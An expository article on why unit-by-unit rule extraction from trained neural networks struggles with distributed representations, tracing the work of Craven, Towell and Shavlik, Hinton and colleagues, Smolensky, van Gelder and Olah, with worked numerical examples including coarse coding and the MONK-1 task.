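# Distributed representations and the failure of unit-by-unit rule extraction from neural networks

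## Reading a trained network one unit at a time

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network with symbolic if-then rules. Researchers took it up in the late 1980s, when networks were learning to diagnose patients and recognise genes, but it was nearly impossible to work out why a network had reached a particular answer. Many early methods produced a rule for each unit, or small processing element, and then combined the rules. This approach ran into trouble with networks that spread one concept over many units. Researchers who study today's large models meet the same trouble when they find single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The unit-by-unit method is simple and works well on a small enough example.

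### Units, weights and activations

A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which usually lies between 0 and 1. The activations of the input layer describe the case. If the case is a patient, one input unit might hold 1 if the patient has an abnormal heart trace and 0 otherwise. The output layer holds the network's answer. One or more layers of hidden units lie between the input and output layers. Connections run forward from layer to layer, and each has a weight, which may be positive, negative or zero.

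A hidden or output unit gets its activation in two steps. The first is a weighted sum. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that surveyed the field before proposing a method of its own, writes the net input to unit i as

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + θᵢ

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i, and θᵢ is the bias of unit i, its predisposition to be active before any signal arrives. The second step squashes this sum into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. A common choice is the logistic function:

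aᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netᵢ))

A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a net input of 5 gives about 0.99, and a net input of −5 gives a little under 0.01. The curve is a smoothed version of a switch that flips when the net input passes zero.

Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, traces the error back through the layers, and adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce it. A network without hidden units can only separate classes with a linear boundary, using a weighted sum of the inputs. Hidden units combine the inputs into intermediate quantities called derived features, which the output units then weigh. Training determines what these features are but does not label them.

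### Why people wanted rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained network "essentially a 'black box'" and compared it to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he claimed a discovery without revealing it. This is a practical problem for people who use networks. A physician who relies on a diagnostic program wants to know how it reaches its decisions. A biologist may care less about the predictions than about which features of the data mattered. Someone who uses a network to correct a rough theory needs the corrected theory in words. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, wrote that without some capacity for explanation, the full potential of trained networks might never be realised.

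The standard that rules had to meet came from an older, symbolic branch of machine learning. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", which Craven quotes. Under this postulate, the results of computer induction should resemble what a human expert would produce from the same observations, and their components should be "directly interpretable in natural language". The standard therefore applies to the parts of a description as well as the whole, and rules for hidden units later failed to meet it.

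On some problems, neural networks predicted better than methods that produce readable models from the start. On a set of 303 heart-disease cases, Craven's networks classified 84.5% of held-out patients correctly, compared with 74.6% for C4.5, then one of the most widely used programs for learning decision trees. The networks had on average 267 weights and biases, which is small by later standards but still far too many to understand by reading them. Rule extraction was an attempt to keep the networks' accuracy in a form people could read.

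### One unit, three rules

Craven's introductory example has no hidden layer at all. Five inputs, x₁ to x₅, each true (1) or false (0), feed one output unit y. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. To keep the arithmetic clean the output unit uses a hard threshold in place of the logistic curve: its activation is 1 if the net input exceeds zero, and 0 otherwise. Three rules describe it, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

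- y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃
- y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅
- y ← x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₅

The second rule applies when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. These inputs contribute 6 + 4 + 0, and the bias brings the sum to 1. The rule doesn't mention x₃ and x₄, so it is valid only if no setting of those two can pull the sum down to zero. Together they add between 0 and 4 (the thesis mistakenly prints the upper limit as 6, which Craven and Shavlik correct in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*). The net input therefore stays between 1 and 5, and the unit is on in every case the rule covers. The third rule works the same way, with x₃ in place of x₂. In the first rule, the three named inputs and the bias give 14 − 9 = 5, and the other inputs can lower this by at most 4, through x₅, which again leaves 1.

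A valid rule may still be needlessly narrow. Adding "and x₄" to any of the three rules would keep it true of the unit, but x₄ has a weight of zero and makes no difference. The rules should therefore also be as general as possible, meaning that removing any condition would make the rule false. All three rules meet this requirement. Removing ¬x₅ from the second, for example, lets the net input range from −3 to 5, so the unit is sometimes off. In any of the three rules, removing x₁ lets the net input fall to −5, and removing any other condition lets it fall to −3.

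The three rules are also complete. If x₁ is false, the unit's input is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so x₁ must be true for the unit to turn on. At least one of x₂ and x₃ must also be true, and if only one is, x₅ must be false. Eight of the 32 possible inputs turn the unit on, and the three rules cover exactly those eight.

A program finds such rules by searching through combinations of conditions. With n true-or-false inputs there are 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, because each input can appear as true, appear as false, or be left out. For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce the number of rules to check. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards being on, so the program can ignore its negation. For an input with a negative weight, the program needs to consider only the negation. That leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or 32 instead of 243 in the example. The program can also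 use the sizes of the weights. If x₁, which has the largest weight, cannot switch the unit on by itself, the program can skip every other single input.

### Cutting a network into pieces

None of this applies directly to a network with a hidden layer, where an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The way round is to treat every hidden unit as though it were the output of its own one-layer network, whose inputs are the real inputs, and to treat the output unit as a one-layer network whose inputs are the hidden units. Each piece then has the form of the example above, and the same search will do for all of them. Craven illustrates the result with five inputs and three hidden units, h₁ to h₃ (∨ means "or"):

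- y ← h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ h₃
- h₁ ← x₁ ∧ x₂
- h₂ ← x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄
- h₃ ← x₅

Substituting each hidden unit's rule into the first line shows that the whole network predicts y when x₁ and x₂ are true, when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or when x₅ is true.

Craven calls this the local approach. The more common name, decompositional, comes from the survey by Andrews and colleagues, who contrasted it with pedagogical extraction, which Craven calls global. A pedagogical method writes rules from inputs to outputs, with no rules for hidden units. The simplest version proposes a rule, feeds the network inputs that fit the rule, and checks the outputs. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling networks into compact form for small devices, still sorts earlier extraction methods into these two categories. It classifies DeepRED as decompositional because DeepRED extends the approach to deep networks by extracting intermediate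 rules layer by layer.

The decompositional approach was attractive largely because it required less searching. The sign of a weight shows which way an input pushes a hidden unit, but a pedagogical search cannot rely on these signs because an input's effect on the final output may change direction depending on the other inputs. With 20 inputs, a pedagogical search has about 3.5 billion candidate rules to consider, compared with about a million for one hidden unit. A million per unit is still a lot, so the programs of the time all used shortcuts, such as limiting the number of conditions in a rule. Rules for hidden units were also expected to show the intermediate steps of the network's reasoning, which input-to-output rules leave out by design.

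### What the cut takes for granted

This method relies on two assumptions. The first is that a hidden unit is always either on, with activation near 1, or off, with activation near 0. A rule such as "if h₁ then y" treats h₁ as either true or false, but a logistic unit can output any value between 0 and 1.

Treating a hidden unit as simply on or off can make the extracted rules wrong, as a small constructed example shows. The unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 is now a hidden unit with a logistic activation function. When only x₁ and x₂ are true, its net input is 1 and its activation is 0.73. When x₃ is also true, its net input is 5 and its activation is 0.99. The extracted rules count both as "on". An output unit with a bias of −3.5 receives this hidden unit's activation through a weight of 4. If "on" is taken to mean 1, the output unit's net input is 0.5 and the rule "if h then y" looks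 valid. The rule is valid when the hidden activation is 0.99, but at 0.73 the output unit's net input is 2.92 − 3.5 = −0.58, so its activation is below 0.5. The combined rules then predict y where the network does not, even though the hidden unit's rule correctly identified when that unit's activation exceeds 0.5.

Towell and Shavlik thought the assumption mild, because a slight change to the logistic function makes it steeper and so closer to a switch. For example, if the net input is multiplied by 5 before the function is applied, a net input of 1 gives an activation of 0.99. This is a reasonable reply when one controls the training. But steepening the function in a network already trained with the ordinary version produces a different network, whose rules may not fit the original. Craven was more doubtful and reported that hidden units in trained networks often use graded values. Output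 units can break the assumption too. When there are several classes, the usual procedure picks the class whose output unit is most active, even if its activation is not near 1.

The second assumption is that "on" means something a person can name. Inputs have names because whoever prepared the data named them, but h₂ only labels a position in a diagram. If h₂ comes on for exactly those patients who have poor circulation, for example, then "if h₂ and h₃ then disease" is medical reasoning that a physician can accept or dispute. If no such description exists, the rule is still just as true, but a physician learns nothing from it.

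Substitution removes the hidden units from the joined rules, leaving only named inputs. This works without difficulty in the three-unit illustration, but in larger networks it can produce too many rules to read. If an output rule requires four hidden units to be on, and each of the four has 20 rules of its own, substitution can turn that one output rule into 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations. A reader could stop at the intermediate level if the hidden units had names, but they can be named only if they stand for nameable things. Craven doubted that they generally do, because networks often learn distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern over many hidden units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

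### Fidelity and comprehensibility

Andrews and colleagues judged the quality of extracted rules by four criteria, which Duch lists in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* as accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Only fidelity is specific to this field. Craven defines it as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted description gives the same classification as the network. The extraction program must not have seen these examples, and they should come from the same source as the real data, so that agreement counts most where cases are most common. Accuracy measures how often the description's classifications are correct, and a description with perfect fidelity repeats the network's mistakes. On the heart-disease data, the decision trees that Craven extracted agreed with their networks on 96.0% of test cases and classified 83.2% correctly.

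Craven acknowledges in the thesis that comprehensibility is harder to measure. He uses size as a proxy, arguing that people find simpler descriptions easier to understand, other things being equal. For a decision tree, he counts the tests and the number of times those tests refer to a feature.

Rules can easily achieve high fidelity if their number doesn't matter. Any network with true-or-false inputs and a finite set of answers can be described exactly by listing every possible input with its answer. For the five-input unit this takes 32 lines. For the DNA strands in Towell and Shavlik's work, which have 57 positions with one of four bases at each, it would take about 2 × 10³⁴. Searching for the most general rules shortens the list, but often by too little. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik observed that an exhaustive search over the links into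 each unit would in the limit reproduce the network's behaviour, but that nobody could carry it out on a network of useful size. Their abridged search tended to give repetitive rules whose conditions were difficult to interpret. In their longer 1993 article, they set its limits so that it found about 300 rules for each of two problems in molecular biology, and noted that closer agreement with the network generally required many more. This is largely because of the links with small weights. The rules leave these links out because each has little effect, but their effects add up, and the only sure way to include them all is to rewrite the whole network as rules.

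Rewording can sometimes simplify a set of rules without reducing its fidelity. The three rules for the five-input unit are equivalent to a single rule that requires x₁ and at least two of the three conditions x₂, x₃ and ¬x₅. The short version agrees with the long one on all 32 input combinations and refers to features four times instead of nine. Towell and Shavlik's own method centred on rules of this "at least m of these n" kind.

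However, the wording of a rule cannot give a unit a meaning it lacks, and counting the rule's features does not show whether the unit has one. The rule h₁ ← x₁ ∧ x₂ has two conditions whether h₁ stands for a recognised symptom or matches no concept that physicians have a name for.

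## Distributed representation as defined in the 1980s

Researchers asked whether hidden units match concepts that people can name before most work on rule extraction was done. By 1986, connectionists, who modelled thought and perception with networks of simple units, had described representations in which a single unit usually doesn't stand for any one thing, and they regarded this as an advantage.

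### One concept, many units

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* by Rumelhart, McClelland and their research group (1986). In a distributed representation, they wrote, each thing corresponds to "a pattern of activity distributed over many computing elements", and each element "is involved in representing many different entities". Craven later blamed distributed representations for hidden units without names.

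A concept can be represented by several units without those units also representing other concepts. Suppose that three hidden units come on together for dogs and for nothing else. A rule that mentions any one of them is still a rule about dogs. A reader can't tell which animal a rule is about only when the same units also take part in the patterns for cats and wolves, because then no single unit shows which animal is present.

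Hinton and colleagues saw that local representations are easier to interpret. When a single unit represents a concept, it provides a "handle" to which a name can be attached, and the network's builder can tell what its parts stand for. But they warned that this sense of understanding is often illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

They saw distribution as a way of building rules and other symbolic descriptions out of parallel hardware, not as a rival to them, though they added that a symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the network does. In one of their examples, a distributed network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, whereas the extractors' if-then rules either apply or do not.

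### Coarse coding

Broadly tuned units can record a position more precisely than the same number of narrowly tuned ones. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. Suppose a network has to record which 1 cm square of a 12 cm square sheet of paper contains a single dot. A local code needs 144 units, one for each square. A coarse code can begin with nine units, each active when the dot is anywhere in its own 4 cm square. Three more sets of units cover the sheet with the same grid, shifted to the right and upwards by 1, 2 and 3 cm. The shifted grids need 16 units each because they have partial squares along the edges, so the total is 57.

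A dot 5.5 cm from the left edge and 2.5 cm from the bottom turns on one unit in each grid:

| Grid | Range across (cm) | Range up (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Shifted 1 cm | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Shifted 2 cm | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Shifted 3 cm | 3 to 7 | 0 to 3 |

Only one small square, from 5 to 6 cm across and 2 to 3 cm up, lies inside all four ranges. Each unit alone narrows the dot's location to an area of 12 square centimetres or more. If the unit from the second grid fails, the other three still place the dot between 4 and 6 cm across and between 2 and 3 cm up. In the local code, losing the dot's unit would leave no record of the dot.

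A code with even fewer units would use 12 for horizontal position and 12 for vertical position. This code can represent one dot but fails for two, because the active units do not indicate which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Coarse zones largely avoid it when the dots are far apart, because each zone covers a specific combination of horizontal and vertical ranges.

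The chapter derives a general relation for circular zones with randomly placed centres. It measures accuracy by the number of different patterns that occur as a point moves a standard distance in a straight line. The pattern changes each time the line enters or leaves a zone, and the line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. With n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, this gives

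accuracy ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

In a plane, doubling the radius doubles the accuracy. An edge in three-dimensional space with an orientation and an end point takes six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. In a k-dimensional space, the accuracy of a local code grows only as the kth root of the number of units.

Wide zones work only if few features are present at once. Two dots close together turn on many of the same units, and the pattern no longer shows which combination of positions produced it. As a rule of thumb, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart suggest zones about as wide as the spacing between features present at the same time.

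The principle also applies to things with no position in space, such as words. A unit can stand for a set of words, and the active units then identify a word as the one member their sets have in common. Hinton and colleagues analysed a network that turns the spelling of a word into its meaning, with each meaning made up of semantic features. Each word activates u of these word-set units, and each unit serves w words. A unit supports every semantic feature of every word in its set, and a feature comes on only if all the active units support it. If each feature belongs to a fraction p of all words, the probability that a given wrong feature comes on is

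f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

Here (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹ is the chance that none of the other words in a set has the feature. If each word activates 10 units, each unit covers 40 words and each feature belongs to 1% of words, f is about 0.000013. The network can then represent four times as many words as it has word-set units, with almost no errors. If each feature belongs to 10% of words, f rises to about 0.85 and the scheme is useless. A layer can therefore represent more items than it has units if the features it must produce are rare enough. Rarity plays a similar role in the 2022 theory of superposition.

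### What distribution was for

Distributed representations were attractive because they were efficient and because they helped networks generalize. This generalization happens because concepts share units, but the sharing also makes individual units hard to interpret. The chapter gives the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the connections from the units that all apes share, and the prediction that chimpanzees like onions comes to depend mainly on the units that distinguish them from other apes. In a network with one unit per animal, learning a new fact about chimpanzees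 would not change the predictions about gorillas unless the designer added another mechanism.

Distributed representation also allows a network to acquire a new concept without a spare unit for it. In a collection of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit is connected to a particular six others is about one in a million. A local scheme would require such a unit, while a distributed one only requires slight changes to many existing weights until a new pattern becomes stable.

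One test of damage tolerance used a small network with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 semantic units. The network learned to match 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings and was right 99.9% of the time. There were enough word-set units to give each word its own, yet after training each unit took part in many words. Removing a single word-set unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words instead of eliminating one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

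Hinton and colleagues also added noise to every connection of the word-set units, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words. All the weights help store each word, so retraining on some words partly repairs the weights for the rest. Hinton and colleagues called this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations. Such storage complicates rule extraction, because no single unit or weight holds the knowledge about a particular word.

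The chapter acknowledges that automatic generalization becomes interference when facts are unrelated. To represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network needs separate groups of units for the animal and for the thing it likes, because a single group cannot easily hold both patterns at the same time. Representing a whole together with its parts is harder still, and the chapter calls it a major stumbling block. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) later attributed the destruction of old knowledge by new learning directly to overlapping patterns. This loss occurs unless training keeps returning to the old examples, and French proposed reducing the overlap.

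### The family-tree network

Someone still has to choose the patterns, and the similarities between them determine what generalizes to what. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used backpropagation to learn them instead. The network learned about 24 people in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, it had to name the relatives who fit. For example, given Colin and "has aunt", it had to turn on two output units, one for each of Colin's aunts. The trees contain 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

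Each person had one input unit and one output unit, so the inputs carried no information about which people were alike. The network had 30 hidden units. The 24 person units fed a group of six, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of 12, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs. After 1,500 passes through the 100 training examples, the network answered all of them correctly. Hinton ran the experiment twice from different starting weights, and the network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other.

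Hinton then examined the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated English people from Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person's pattern closely resembled that of the Italian in the same position in the other family tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family, although the training data did not label people by generation or branch.

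None of the six units for the first person encoded that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is female no matter whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton noted that encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful if the relationships had included "spouse".

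These results give mixed support for writing a rule for each hidden unit. A rule about unit 1 would be a rule about nationality. A rule that treats unit 2 as only "on" or "off" would have to group the middle generation with one of the others. Hinton offered no such interpretation for the other three person units or for the 12 units in the central layer, where the network first combines information about the person and the relationship.

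The example also shows that whether a representation is distributed depends on which concepts one considers. Each person is a pattern over six units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many people, so the representation of people meets both conditions of the 1986 definition. Nationality, however, is represented mostly by one unit. Unit-by-unit rules remain readable when people are spread over several units, as long as each unit stands for a nameable property of people, but they become obscure when the properties themselves are spread out.

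Hinton could describe a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, instead of naming what its activity means, such as "old". Each unit divides the people into two sets, and good units make divisions that help to express the regularities of the domain. A division can do this whether or not ordinary language has a name for it, so a learning procedure can find useful units that are hard for a reader to interpret.

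To make the weights easier to interpret, he also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that a weight stayed large only if it helped to reduce the error. Without this step, known as weight decay, 573 passes through the examples would have been enough to make the error negligible. Weight decay can also make a network harder to interpret, because it sometimes splits one job between two units. Its penalty grows with the square of each weight, so two weights of half the size have a total penalty of (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² = 0.5w², half that of a single weight w.

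### Units or patterns as coordinates

If meaning may lie in patterns, one can try to describe the network directly by its patterns. Paul Smolensky examined this option in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The activity of a layer is a point in a space. One can give its position by the activation of each unit, which is the neural description, or by the strength of each meaningful pattern, which is the conceptual description.

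Two units are enough to show the idea. Let one pattern turn both units up equally, and let the other turn the first unit up and the second down. If the strengths of these patterns are s and d, then

a₁ = s + d and a₂ = s − d

so s = (a₁ + a₂)/2 and d = (a₁ − a₂)/2. Activations of 0.9 and 0.5 are the same state as pattern strengths of 0.7 and 0.2. The translation loses nothing as long as there are as many patterns as units and no pattern is a mixture of the others.

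The two descriptions are fully equivalent if the network is linear, meaning that each unit passes on its weighted sum without squashing it. Write a for the activations in one layer and b for those in the next, so that b = Wa, where W holds the weights. If the columns of P and Q are the chosen patterns in the two layers, then a = Pc and b = Qe, where c and e list the pattern strengths. It follows that

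e = (Q⁻¹WP)c

Each pattern strength in the later layer is again a weighted sum of the pattern strengths in the earlier layer. Replacing the units with patterns throughout would give a network of the same kind, and nothing in its behaviour would single out the original units.

The squashing function breaks this equivalence because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose the net inputs to the two units are both 2, so the input has s = 2 and d = 0. The logistic function turns both into 0.88, so the output has s = 0.88. If the other pattern is then added to the input at d = 2, the net inputs become 4 and 0 and the activations become 0.98 and 0.5. The output strength of the first pattern drops to 0.74, although its input strength has not changed, so its output strength cannot be predicted by any law about the first pattern alone.

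Anyone interpreting a nonlinear network therefore faces a trade-off between exact laws and variables that can be named. The laws are exact and simple when stated for individual units, since each unit's activation depends only on its own net input, but the units may not correspond to anything we can name. Patterns of activity may have names, but a simple rule captures only approximately how their strengths affect one another. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, Smolensky (1987) accepted this limit for intuitive thought, as opposed to the conscious following of rules. In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, he placed a network's variables below the level of the concepts that people consciously use. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, read him as saying that a hidden unit cannot be interpreted apart from its context.

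Researchers could still find meaningful patterns, and they soon looked for them with cluster and component analyses of trained networks. But finding the patterns would not automatically produce rules as exact as those for the units.

### Superposed storage

The 1986 definition was influential but loose. The philosopher Tim van Gelder described its faults in his survey of the concept, *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991). The definition covers patterns of activity but omits patterns of weights, which also store knowledge in distributed form. It is also too broad, because it includes a pocket calculator's memory. The calculator represents a number as a pattern of bits in a register, and each bit takes part in representing many numbers, yet nobody would call this memory distributed in any interesting sense. Other definitions differed so much that the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, whom van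 Gelder quotes, thought the term had "lost its usefulness".

Some writers called a representation distributed if it merely used many units where one would do. Van Gelder calls such a representation "extended" and points out that extra units do not by themselves make it tolerant of damage. For example, writing the number N as a string of N bits takes far more space than writing it in binary but is no more reliable. Tolerance requires an encoding in which no single unit is crucial, as in the four overlapping grids.

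Van Gelder himself defined distributed representation in terms of superposition. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes this as "multiple contents represented over the same space", so that one state of the network represents many things at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be a set of units that stores several items as patterns of activity, or a set of weights that encodes several associations. Items may share all or only some of their resources, so superposition comes in degrees.

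Superposition now has a narrower sense, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Van Gelder's definition doesn't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. A Hopfield network, which stores memories as stable patterns over a single group of units, is a clear case of superposed storage because every memory uses the same weights. Yet it holds only about 18 distinct memories for every 100 units, according to an estimate in LibreTexts.

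LibreTexts objects that superposition does not distinguish connectionist representations from older symbolic ones. If concepts are sets of features, then "furry" helps represent both cats and dogs, and symbolic models in psychology had long represented concepts this way. The objection also matters for interpreting hidden units, because a feature shared by several concepts can still have its own unit and a clear name.

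Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes these cases as "composition" and "superposition", using coloured shapes as an example. In composition, eight neurons can represent any of the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. But four on-or-off neurons also have 16 possible states, enough to give each coloured shape its own code. Olah counts a dense code like this as maximal superposition, and it generally has no neuron for green. Both codes fit the 1986 definition because they represent each object as a pattern over several neurons and use each neuron for several objects.

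Olah argues that composition and superposition compete. Composition helps a network generalize, because what it learns about green things carries over to new shapes. Superposition uses fewer neurons, but a network can use it less when more features can occur together in any combination. Hinton and colleagues had listed generalization and efficiency as advantages of the same kind of representation, though they knew that coarse coding fails when features are crowded together. Olah does not claim to be the first to draw the distinction and asks readers to point out earlier work that did.

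## How a unit's rule can be correct and still mean little

A hidden layer can record two simple concepts without any loss and still have no unit that stands for either. A reader may then learn little from the rules for its units, even if those rules are correct in every case. Two small examples show this. In the first, on-or-off rules also lose information, but in the second every rule is exact.

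### Two concepts in two units

Let a and b be two concepts, each +1 when true and −1 when false. Two hidden units receive them:

h₁ = tanh(w(a + b))

h₂ = tanh(w(a − b))

Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the logistic function, but it runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when the net input is 0. The weight w is positive. M stands for tanh(2w), the highest activation either unit reaches. If w is 1, M is 0.96.

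| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | M | 0 | M | M |
| true | false | 0 | M | M | −M |
| false | true | 0 | −M | −M | M |
| false | false | −M | 0 | −M | −M |

The sum of the two activations is always M times a, and the difference is always M times b. An output unit with a positive weight on h₁ and an equal negative weight on h₂ will therefore always output b correctly.

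A rule extractor that treats units as on or off needs a cut-off. Half the maximum, M/2, is a natural choice, and it gives two rules:

- h₁ ← a ∧ b
- h₂ ← a ∧ ¬b

Both rules are correct in all four cases. But when a is false, both units are off whether b is true or false. Any rule for b that uses only these on-or-off values must give the same answer in those two cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If the four cases are equally common, the best possible rule for b has a fidelity of 75%. The rule a ← h₁ ∨ h₂ is correct in all four cases, so a can still be recovered.

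Moving the cut-off doesn't help. At −M/2, h₁ is on when a or b is true and h₂ is on when a is true or b is false, so both units are on whenever a is true, and b can't be recovered from the rules. At zero, each unit's net input equals the cut-off in two of the four cases. Towell and Shavlik's remedy of steepening the curve doesn't resolve those cases, because it multiplies a net input that is zero.

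A careful extraction method could at least detect the problem. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, matched each unit's weights to the nearest ideal weights for a symbolic rule and measured the mismatch. For h₁, their formula gives a tie between "a and b" and "a or b", with a mismatch of 33% at every value of w. On their own simple logic problems, the average mismatch for hidden units was below 1%.

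Two cut-offs per unit are enough to recover everything. If an activation counts as high above M/2 and low below −M/2, then b is true exactly when h₁ is high or h₂ is low, and the fidelity is 100%. The rules are still awkward to read. "h₁ is high" describes a and b together, and a reader who cares only about b has to consult two units, each of which also depends on a.

### The same activity along different axes

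The trouble disappears if the rules refer to the pattern strengths s and d from Smolensky's kind of description, here (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2. One rule per concept is then enough:

- a ← s > 0
- b ← d > 0

This is a change of basis, which describes the same activations along a different set of directions. On a graph with h₁ across and h₂ up, the four cases are the corners of a diamond, with two corners on each axis. Along either axis, the corners fall at three places: M, 0 and −M. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the diamond a square, and the corners then fall at only two places along each axis. The middle value, which made the single cut-off fail, arose because one unit mixed two concepts.

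The new rules also hold when a and b take values between −1 and 1. Suppose w is 1, a is 1 and b is 0.5. The activations are 0.91 and 0.46, so s is 0.68, compared with 0.48 when b is fully true or fully false. The strength of the pattern for a therefore depends on b, as we would expect from the interference in Smolensky's trade-off, but the pattern's sign depends only on a. Because tanh always rises and is symmetric about zero, h₁ + h₂ is positive exactly when a + b is greater than b − a, that is, when a is positive. The same reasoning works for d and b. We can therefore give an exact rule for the signs of these patterns, but not for their strengths.

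Finding the right axes was easy only because a and b were known in advance. If the four cases are equally common, h₁ and h₂ vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated, so the activity varies equally in every direction. A method that looked for the directions of greatest variation in the activations alone could not distinguish s and d from the units' own axes, or from any other pair of perpendicular axes.

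### Exact rules for three hidden units

The second example comes from a standard test, *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), which compared learning programs on three artificial tasks about robots. Each robot has a head shape and a body shape (round, square or octagonal), wears a jacket in one of four colours, and holds one of three objects. It also either smiles or doesn't, and either wears a tie or doesn't, so there are 432 possible robots. In the first task, MONK-1, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red. Exactly half of the possible robots belong to the class.

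Alexander and Mozer trained a network on 124 of these robots, with 17 inputs (one for each value of each attribute), three hidden units and one output. Both the network and the rules they extracted from it unit by unit classified all 432 robots correctly. A constructed set of rules for a network of this size shows how little such a score says about the hidden units:

- H₁ ← at least 2 of (head square, body square, jacket not red)
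- H₂ ← at least 2 of (head round, body round, jacket not red)
- H₃ ← at least 2 of (head octagonal, body octagonal, jacket not red)
- y ← at least 2 of (¬H₁, ¬H₂, ¬H₃)

Ordinary units can follow these rules. If inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, H₁ needs equal positive weights on "head square" and "body square", a negative weight of the same size on "jacket red", and zero for its bias and its other 14 weights. These are the ideal weights for such a rule, so Alexander and Mozer's measure of mismatch would be zero. With large weights, the unit is also almost fully on or almost fully off in every case.

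The rules treat robots with the same jacket and the same relation between shapes alike, so four kinds of robot cover all the cases:

| Jacket | Shapes | Robots | Hidden units on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not red | same | 108 | one | in the class |
| not red | different | 216 | two | not in the class |
| red | same | 36 | one | in the class |
| red | different | 72 | none | in the class |

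When the jacket is not red, each hidden unit already has one of the two conditions it needs, so H₁ is on if at least one of the shapes is square. A robot with a square head and a round body turns on H₁ and H₂. That leaves only one unit off, and the output rule requires two. If both shapes are square, only H₁ is on and the output rule applies. When the jacket is red, H₁ needs both shapes to be square. At most one unit can be on, because a robot can't be square all over and round all over, so the output rule always applies.

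No hidden unit stands for either of the two concepts that define the class, "shapes match" and "jacket red". H₁ is on when at least one shape is square for robots without a red jacket, and when both shapes are square for robots with one. If "on" is read as "shapes match", H₁ is right for 192 of the 432 robots. If "off" is read that way, it is right for 240, but always answering "no match" would be right for 288. If "off" is read as "jacket red", H₁ is right for 276 robots, while always answering "not red" would be right for 324. The other two units do equally badly, since the three rules differ only in the shape they mention.

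Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output rule gives the right answer. Two hidden units that are off can be chosen in three ways, and each unit can be off in three ways, which gives 27 combinations of conditions. These simplify to "same shape or red jacket", but only by using the fact that each head and each body has exactly one shape. The meaning comes from the four rules together, so a reader can't get any of it from H₁'s rule alone.

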